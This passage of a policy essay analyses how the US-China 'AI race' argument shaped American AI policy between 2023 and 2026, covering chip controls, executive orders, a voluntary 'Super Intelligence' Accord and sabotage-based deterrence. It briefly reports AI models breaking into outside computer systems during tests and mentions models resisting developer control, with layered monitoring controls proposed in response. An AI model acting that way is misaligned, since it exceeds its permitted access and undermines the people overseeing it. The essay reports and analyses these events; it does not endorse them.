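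More recently, the AI Now Institute has turned to military AI. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that the race helps companies "avert safety and security scrutiny" of their military products.

Congress passed neither the competition bills that the trade group attacked nor the privacy bill. The race argument may have helped block them, but the companies had many other arguments and allies, and Congress fails to pass most bills.

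### The same race, opposite demands

The race narrative is not simply a tool of the technology industry, because the companies that use it want different policies. Supporters and opponents of chip export controls accuse each other of helping China. Anthropic wants Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls.

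Defence companies have used the race to argue for military spending. In 2023, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale and Palantir both won large contracts. However, Scale's $249 million deal dates from 2022, so Wang's testimony cannot have led to it.

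Investors have often used the race argument to oppose regulation. Marc Andreessen, whose firm paid for the website against California's SB 1047, wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance. Many safety advocates see AI itself as the greater danger but have also supported export controls, because a larger American lead might leave more time for alignment work.

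These groups could support the same controls without agreeing on their purpose. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, told Robert Wiblin that there was very little agreement on what the controls were meant to achieve. In her view, "China bad" was one of the few things people in American politics could agree on, so a measure that hurt China could win support from people who had not decided how to tell whether it was working.

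Both parties in Congress cheered the 2022 controls, according to The Wire China (2025), and Republicans wanted more. Triolo puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the chip industry's money does not explain the controls. An AI developer might gain from keeping chips away from Chinese competitors, but the officials who planned the controls had been worried about AI years before there was much money in it.

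The coalition weakened once Trump's advisers took over. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift from protecting America's advantage in chips to exploiting it by exporting American hardware and models. It attributes the change partly to technology companies that needed new markets. The advisers' doubts about AGI were also a reason to favor exports.

### Whether the people making the argument believe it

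Critics accuse AI companies and hawks of exaggerating the threat from China. The usual reply is that many of the accused sincerely believe what they say. Both could be right, because people can exaggerate a threat they sincerely believe in, so their sincerity doesn't show that China is racing.

Some claims look like salesmanship. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Nobody has since produced evidence of such a project. Helberg's 2024 statement was no better supported by evidence, though he may have known things the commission could not publish.

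Schmidt's forecast that China would be ahead in AI by 2025 was wrong. Chinese models were still some months behind American ones in 2026 by most measurements. But he was forecasting eight years ahead in a young field, and he was right that China would become the main competitor.

There is also good evidence that Matheny and Amodei are sincere. Matheny was studying existential risk long before AI companies had much money to spend in Washington. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo cites the remark to show how far Amodei has since moved, but it also shows that he feared AI before his company and its commercial interests existed.

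Wang is harder to classify. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he and Schmidt co-authored, warned that officials in a race might accept a frightening risk of losing control. He may have wanted contracts and also been worried. People often hold beliefs that suit their interests, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the belief or the interest came first.

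A speaker's estimate of how close China is may depend on the policy the speaker wants. After DeepSeek released R1, Sacks said that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had therefore been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks wanted fewer rules, which is easier to justify if China is close behind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted chip controls, which are easier to justify if they are holding China back. He said that people had overhyped DeepSeek and that it might become a closer competitor if it had far more chips.

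Neither estimate was absurd, since R1 was a few months behind the best American model. But both are weaker evidence about China than an estimate that hurt the speaker's own case. A model developer that said China was not racing, while asking for relief from safety rules, would be much more credible.

### What lobbying records can prove

American law requires lobbyists to disclose each quarter who pays them and roughly how much, which issues and bills they worked on, and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. Anyone can check whether Nvidia lobbied the Commerce Department about export controls in a particular quarter. But lobbyists don't have to name the officials they met, say which side of a bill they were on, or describe their arguments, so the records can't show how often anyone mentioned China.

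Lobbying disclosures also leave out much of the persuasion. Testimony at hearings, newspaper essays and replies to public consultations do not count as lobbying contacts. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying does not have to register. Political committees like Leading the Future must name their donors, but non-profits can usually keep theirs secret.

Together with public statements, the records can show that a company asked for a policy, gave the race as its reason and later got what it wanted. Even then, officials may have made their decision before the company asked. OpenAI sent its submission on the Action Plan in March 2025, and the plan released that July also supported data centres and government use of AI. But Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, more than seven weeks before the submission.

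Failed lobbying is also informative. Chip companies had strong reasons to oppose the 2022 controls but could not stop them. Under Trump, Nvidia won permission to sell some powerful chips to China. Its commercial interest was the same in both cases, so its lobbying spending probably explains less of the difference than the views of the officials it lobbied. To find out what influenced those officials, a researcher needs evidence like WIRED's account of the breakfast with Estevez, which establishes who proposed a measure, to whom and when. But people describing such meetings may remember their own role as larger than it was.

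## What the race argument has changed in American policy

Between 2023 and 2026, the federal government stopped requiring AI developers to report on their most powerful models and began asking them to cooperate voluntarily. Language about an AI race became more common in the same years. It did not necessarily cause the policy changes, because a government that disliked regulation for other reasons would have made many of them anyway. Officials' private reasons may never be known, but their public orders and plans show how each measure mentions the race and what it did to safety rules.

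### The 2023 order and its repeal

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its strictest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, the security protecting the model's weights and the results of its safety tests, but the department could not stop a release.

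Biden's order describes responsible innovation as a way for the United States to lead in AI. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum with the same goal. In it, he asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time) for dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, traces the repeal to a larger order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on subjects from climate to immigration.

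Three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend or rewrite whatever conflicted with that aim. The new order also calls for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." It doesn't mention a race, name China or any other opponent, or set a goal to reach first. But parts of the race frame were already there, because "dominance" implies rivals and "barriers" implies that caution weakens the country's position.

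Opposition to Biden's policies explains the repeal better than the race argument does. Republicans had promised it in their July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. DeepSeek published R1 on the same day as the repeal, so the alarm over R1, which David Sacks later cited to defend the repeal, cannot have been a reason for it.

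Some safeguards survived. Trump gave his budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on federal agencies' own use of AI, and the versions it issued in April 2025 still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before relying on them. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept their agreements to give the government access to new models. The main loss was compulsory reporting, so after January 2025 federal officials relied largely on what companies chose to tell them about their most powerful models.

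### From a safety institute to a standards centre

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for technical measurement. The institute had no power to regulate. The Congressional Research Service points out that the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover other leading developers or provide for publishing test results.

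In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" from its instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's outside researchers. NIST's new instructions asked them to reduce ideological bias, and asked one group to develop AI testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never issued a binding standard, so it is unclear which limits he meant.

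The centre continued to test models for dangers to national security, such as skill in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found them less capable and less secure than American ones.

Competition with China may therefore have helped the testing survive. An office that compares American and Chinese models is obviously useful to a government that thinks it is in a race. The new administration saw an office devoted to AI safety in general as a leftover from the previous administration. The dislike of regulation and the dispute over bias are enough to explain why "safety" disappeared from the name.

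### The plan called "Winning the Race"

The replacement order had given Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They published it on July 23, 2025, as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It contains about 90 recommendations for faster innovation, more data centres and electricity, and a stronger position abroad.

Several of the advisers' proposals would weaken existing or possible rules. The advisers proposed asking businesses which federal regulations hinder AI, considering a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding, and reviewing investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden. They also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

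Other recommendations would improve safety. The advisers called for research into how AI models work internally and how to control them, noting that the armed forces can hardly depend on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. They wanted the renamed centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. They also wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers, and proposed checking the location of advanced chips to detect smuggling.

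The race argument supports these measures because a government that wants to stay ahead needs reliable weapons, protection against model theft, and knowledge of how good its rival's systems are. The argument is harder to reconcile with safety measures that take developers' time. The plan wouldn't require a company to test a model for loss of control before releasing it, or to delay the release if the test went badly.

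Parts of the plan had nothing to do with China. On the day it came out, Trump signed three related orders. Two, on faster permits for data centres and on AI exports, fit the race argument. The third barred federal agencies from buying what the administration called "woke AI", which has no clear connection with beating a rival. OpenAI and other companies had also asked for some of the same policies in their submissions, for commercial reasons.

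### The Genesis Mission

In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order issued on November 24, Trump declared that "America is in a race for global technology dominance". He directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, use it to train AI models for science, and build AI agents that could test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

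Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is the closest the government has come to the programme to acquire AGI that the U.S.-China commission wanted in 2024, but the resemblance is mostly in the wording. The mission is meant to speed up work on subjects such as energy, materials and biotechnology, using laboratories that the government already owned.

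It removed no safety rule, and it requires vetting and cybersecurity measures for people who use the platform. The department would probably have built something similar anyway, since it had proposed a large programme of AI for science and security in 2024, under Biden. The race may be why that earlier idea got a president's attention and a set of short deadlines.

### The order against state laws

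Trump relied on the race argument most openly in December 2025. His order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It states that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and that state laws were hindering them.

Trump's more specific complaints were that fifty sets of rules are hard for small companies to follow, that some states make developers build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate business outside their own borders. As an example of bias, he cited a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. That law mainly covers AI that companies use in decisions about people's jobs, loans or housing. It would hardly slow the training of a frontier model, so a government worried only about China would have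 had little reason to single it out.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used other kinds of pressure:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the most "onerous" laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal fund for broadband.
- Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
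- Two federal commissions would look for ways to override state rules on disclosure and on what models may output.

The effect on safety depends on which laws the administration targets. In September 2025, California passed a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump doesn't name this law in the order, but he asks the commerce secretary to identify laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. A developer could argue that California's law does this.

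Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but leave alone state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. He did not exempt rules about catastrophic risks, though he left room for more exemptions. The administration published a National Policy Framework in March 2026, and the Congressional Research Service mentions a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the states by early December 2026.

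In the summer of 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters such as Ted Cruz warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Many of the senators who voted against it regularly spoke of beating China, but they did not accept this way of doing it. They also had to answer to governors and to parents worried about what chatbots were telling their children.

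AI companies had wanted relief from state laws for months, and OpenAI had asked for it in March 2025. The order gave the industry much of what it had failed to get from Congress. The race argument was a more appealing public justification than lower compliance costs.

### Early access to powerful models

By the middle of 2026, AI systems were so good at breaking into computers that the administration wanted access to them before other people had it. On June 2 Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed the National Security Agency and other departments to develop a secret test of how well models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners,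 such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Drafts of the order had asked for 90 days. The final text doesn't explain the change, but it clearly reflects a concern with staying ahead. In its opening lines, Trump says America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and a later clause states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists remaining "the global leader in AI innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure among the order's purposes.

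Delaying a model's release need not slow research, so a longer window mainly loses the company sales and users. The shorter window therefore makes most sense if the race is for market share, or if the companies simply wanted to sell sooner. Sacks estimated that same month that the United States was six to nine months ahead. If development did stop while officials examined a model, 90 days would use up between a third and a half of that lead, and 30 days between a ninth and a sixth.

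Safety is also an argument for keeping the government review to 30 days. Banks, hospitals and power companies can use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and a longer review would have delayed their access. Asking for only 30 days may also persuade more developers to take part.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the dangers. It also describes a shift in federal policy since 2023 from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The test in the June order fits that shift because it measures only cyber skills. A model that could help with a biological weapon, or that resisted its developers' control, would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.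 The order does not name the AI standards centre and gives its parent agency only an advisory role.

Even so, Trump, who had repealed Biden's reporting rule, was now asking for early access to the models themselves, which that rule had not included. The Congressional Research Service notes that his administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber skills, a much heavier intervention than anything in the 2023 order. When officials saw an immediate threat to security, they intervened even though it delayed an American company in a field that Trump wanted America to dominate.

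In a memorandum on June 5, Trump told the security services to speed up their use of AI and called for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

In the summer of 2026, several American companies admitted that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. By September, Dario Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed with him.

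Trump answered the next day, September 13. As Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he said America was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." He conceded that the government could "put guardrails" on AI but gave no details. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

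These arguments differ, and only some depend on the race. If losing to China would be terrible, a president might accept a large danger to avoid it. If the dangers will never happen, he takes no risk by rejecting a slowdown, and could reject one even if China did not exist. The claim that winning reduces the risk resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a lead, but Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead to work on alignment, and Trump mentioned no such plan.

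According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump's allies similarly dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving. Garekar thought a divided Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

### The name and the Accord

By September 23, Trump was calling AI "Super Intelligence". *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) pointed out that the phrase was already a technical term.

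On September 29, Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services and promised not to "stifle" the technology, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Later that day he signed an order that made the new name official but changed no safety rule, and he called on Congress to write the name into law.

On the same day he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which again means AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The text takes up a single page, followed by a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

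1. Internal controls watch a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside does its own check.
4. A committee of independent directors hears from all of them and makes sure the company puts things right.

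This covers more than the June order, which deals only with hacking skills in the weeks before release. It also addresses a failure that was in the news that day. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. With the fourth layer in place, such a warning could reach independent directors even if the executives ignored it.

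The directors would still have to act on it, and nobody outside the company could make them. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, though not to slow down, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

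Basu interprets the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the incidents. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance had said much the same in Paris in February 2025, when he told other governments that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

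### From October to December

On October 4 Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes its mission, which is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its other tasks are to protect Americans' interests and to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies.

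Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that oversees companies' financial audits, so he knows the kind of checks the Accord describes. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office and a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

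Observers disagreed about what the force was for. International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026) described its mission as having more to do with American dominance than with regulation. When the force first met in mid-October, Christoph (2026) wrote in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, on the conservative site RedState, that its task was to regulate AI without giving up America's advantage. On either reading, the body that might propose binding rules is also responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI.

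The renaming order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That deadline fell on November 28, but no definition appears to be public as of early December, and the old definition of AI applies for now. Congress does not appear to have adopted the new name.

The legal definition of "Super Intelligence" could affect safety policy. If it covers even spam filters, legislators who want to restrict superintelligence in the older sense will need another term for it, and will have to explain to voters why they would restrict one kind of AI while promoting the other. A narrower definition would require agencies to stop using the name for most of the AI they buy.

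### Where the race gave way

The government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which it would not have done if fear of losing to China had driven policy. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export controls. It reversed the decision that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. Three days later he signed the order that cited a race for supremacy as a reason to override state AI laws.

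The two decisions are compatible if the race is for customers, but very hard to reconcile if the race is to reach AGI. The administration has used "race" in both senses, and in December 2025 each sense supported what an American company wanted.

Immigration is another exception. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire foreign engineers and researchers. A government that put the race first would have made it easier for these people to come, but Trump gave priority to his older commitment to restricting immigration.

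Administrations have also used the race argument to support very different policies. Biden's cited American leadership to justify model testing and strict export controls, while Trump's cited it to oppose "burdensome" rules. Because both believed that the United States had to stay ahead of China, that belief cannot explain why one added safety requirements and the other removed them.

### How much the frame caused

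The administration's belief in deregulation probably decided the general direction of its AI policy. In his first two weeks, Trump also ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one they proposed, in every field from banking to energy. Sacks was responsible for both AI and cryptocurrency, and the administration loosened the rules for cryptocurrency as well, though nobody thinks the first country to develop a better digital currency will dominate the world. The administration would very likely have removed some AI rules even without any talk of a race.

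Industry interest explains much of the detail. Most of the large companies would have chosen a light national standard, early sales and voluntary controls. But industry interest can't explain everything, since companies disagreed over chips, and the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to one of its products.

| Measure | How it mentions the race | Effect on safety provisions | Probable main cause |
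|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 order, January 2025 | Dominance, with no mention of a race or China | Ended compulsory reporting | Opposition to regulation and to Biden's policies |
| New name for the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Foreign AI as a threat to assess | Kept security testing, dropped wider safety work | The same, though rivalry helped testing survive |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | In the title | Put rules under review, added research and evaluations | A mixture of all three |
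| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | In the opening lines | Removed none | Older plans, with urgency from the race |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | As the main reason | Put state rules at risk | Industry interest and opposition to regulation |
| Early access order, June 2026 | Leadership and dominance | Added voluntary access, disclaimed licensing | New hacking abilities, with limits set partly by the race |
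| Refusal to slow down and the Accord, September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins" | Added voluntary controls | The race, along with doubts about the danger |

The race argument seems to have mattered most in September 2026, when Trump refused to slow AI development and gave China as his reason. By then the incidents had made the danger harder to dismiss, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, and the heads of the largest AI developers had said they would accept a slower pace. If Trump had only wanted to help the industry, he could have agreed with them.

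This is suggestive, but it is a single case with several possible explanations. Huang and other business leaders opposed a slowdown, so the industry was not united. Amodei and Altman wanted a coordinated slowdown, but supporting one in an essay is easier than obeying one required by law. Trump had also just said that he did not believe in the dangers, and if he meant it, he had reason to reject a slowdown even without a race.

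The race argument's influence is probably clearest in what the government would not consider. Trump responded to the incidents with measures that included outside auditors, independent directors and a task force that answers to him. He did not ask Congress to make the Accord's four layers compulsory, though this would barely have delayed companies that meant to keep their promise. An official who simply opposes regulation would also object to such a rule, but would have to argue that it was a bad one. The race argument lets officials reject it without discussing its merits, on the grounds that any rule might help China.

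## How governments respond to one another's racing

American officials who reject safety rules for fear of helping China are speaking mainly to Americans, but the Chinese government hears them too. Its response can set off a security dilemma, which in AI would develop in four steps:

1. One state speeds up its AI work or restricts its rival's supply of chips.
2. The rival concludes that the first state is hostile, and retaliates or speeds up too.
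3. Both states keep more of their work secret.
4. Working together on safety becomes harder, even where both face the same danger.

A government can stop at any step. Since 2022, the United States and China have clearly taken the first two steps and part of the third. Safety talks stopped for a long time, but they resumed in 2026 while the chip controls were still in force.

### Chip controls and China's response

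The Biden administration described its October 2022 chip controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses. Chinese leaders thought the aim was much broader. In March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". He was referring to more than chips, but he had some reason to be suspicious, because the Biden administration did want the largest lead it could get.

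China's retaliation became faster and more damaging over the next three years.

| American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| October 2022: blocks sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment | December 2022: complains to the World Trade Organization. May 2023: bars chips made by the American company Micron from critical infrastructure |
| 2023: persuades Japan and the Netherlands to restrict equipment too | August 2023: requires export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips |
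| December 2, 2024: adds about 140 companies to a trade blacklist | December 3, 2024: bans sales of both metals to the United States |
| September 2025: extends the blacklist to the companies' subsidiaries | October 2025: greatly widens its controls on rare earths |

Trump and Xi agreed at the end of October 2025 to suspend the last pair of measures for a year. Chips were not the only cause of the escalation, since China had also restricted rare earths that April in response to Trump's tariffs. But in December 2024 China responded within one day, which leaves little doubt that chip controls prompted that response. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo counts the minerals restrictions among the harms of the American policy, because they threatened to stop production at electric vehicle makers and other companies.

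US export controls on advanced chips slowed Chinese AI companies down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on these chips and had never been money. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, even though these were worse than Nvidia's. In May 2024 the Chinese state set up its largest chip fund so far, worth 344 billion yuan, though it had subsidised chip-making since 2014 and would have wanted its own industry anyway.

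Chinese buyers ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington relaxed the controls, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He said in November 2026 that this was because China was building up its own supply, though he thought Chinese chip-makers were probably still many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Lifting a restriction may therefore not undo its effects, because a government that has lost its supply once will expect to lose it again.

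This fits the second step of the security dilemma, but it isn't evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, since China would also want a secure supply of chips for its factories.

### Secrecy, and two years without talks

The evidence for growing secrecy is mixed. Triolo warned in 2025 that American companies were moving towards closed development, in which they would not release their most advanced systems and even allied governments could not tell how close anyone was to AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported early that year that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. But Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights. Most of the secrecy is American, and companies would keep their best methods from competitors even if the two countries were on good terms.

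A dispute over tracking the location of chips shows the suspicion between the United States and China. Some members of Congress wanted advanced chips to report their location so that officials could catch smugglers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shut-off functions. Nvidia said the chip had no such back doors. The same technology could one day help inspectors confirm that both countries were keeping an agreement, but Chinese officials first encountered it as a way for the United States to enforce export controls.

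American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024 but reached no concrete agreements, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts. The two governments held no further talks for over two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was advancing and how many incidents there had been.

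Chip controls evidently make cooperation between the United States and China harder, but not impossible. Triolo blames the controls for blocking progress on safety, since no global rules can work without China. They are probably part of the explanation, but the gap also covered a change of American president and a trade war. In November 2024, Biden and Xi still agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, and three days later Trump and Xi reached another agreement on military AI.

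### When a rival might attack

The most dangerous response to a rival's progress is to sabotage it or go to war over it. Triolo fears that as companies approach AGI, uncertainty about who is ahead could lead either government to consider cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres.

The political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that before a government used force against a rival, its leaders would need a motive, such as the fear that falling behind threatened their state's survival. They would also have to decide that force was likely to work and that they could bear the consequences. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could be as dangerous as a true one.

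The risk of nuclear war a government would accept to stop a rival depends heavily on these beliefs. On the scale used earlier, suppose a government values the present situation at 90, a nuclear war at 0 and its rival's victory at L, and is sure the rival will win if left alone. If an attack doesn't cause nuclear war, it has a 50% chance of restoring the present situation, and otherwise the rival still wins. If L is 10, the government would attack even at a nearly 80% risk of nuclear war. If L is 70, it would accept a risk of up to 12.5%. If the attack's chance of success is only 10%, these limits fall to about 44% and 3%.

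Few real governments would be so sure that the rival was about to win. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

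China might also have good reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could prefer to follow closely behind the United States, copying American discoveries and putting them to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy the research they hoped to copy. China's leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

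Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI facilities by hardening or hiding them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by being open or sharing technology. These methods can conflict, because a hidden data centre is harder to hit but also more alarming to a rival that suspects it exists. Threats of retaliation are weak against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know who did it.

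### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to disable its project. They think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

A rival could escalate from spying to secretly spoiling a training run, then to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to bombing them. To reduce the danger of a wider war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

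Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI projects, is attractive mainly because it requires no trust. A government that doesn't believe it could lose control of AI, and would never sign a treaty to prevent that, might still hold back if it expected an attack. This works only if rivals can detect dangerous progress, everyone knows which actions would provoke an attack, and the attack would be effective.

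The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation against a state that uses its weapons, while MAIM threatens an attack on a state that is still developing a technology. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examine the comparison critically in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that a missile launch is unmistakable, while progress in AI is hard to observe and nobody has agreed on which advances would justify an attack.

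Poor visibility into rivals' AI projects could lead governments to attack by mistake. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of starting a forbidden project in a given year. Suppose also that spies would detect such a project 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about one alarm in three would be real, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a rival that had no such project.

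It is also unclear where the red line should be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI that improves itself with little human help. But automation grows gradually, and Anthropic says Claude already leads 26% of its AI research and development. China would have to decide whether to attack at 50%, 90% or 99%, using figures it could not check. A red line near full automation would leave little time to act, while an earlier one would forbid work that American companies now do every day.

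Sabotage may only delay an AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. AI developers can similarly resume an interrupted training run, because they regularly save copies of the model. But the largest data centres need so much electricity that they are much easier to find than submarines, and a rival that could keep interrupting them might not need to destroy them.

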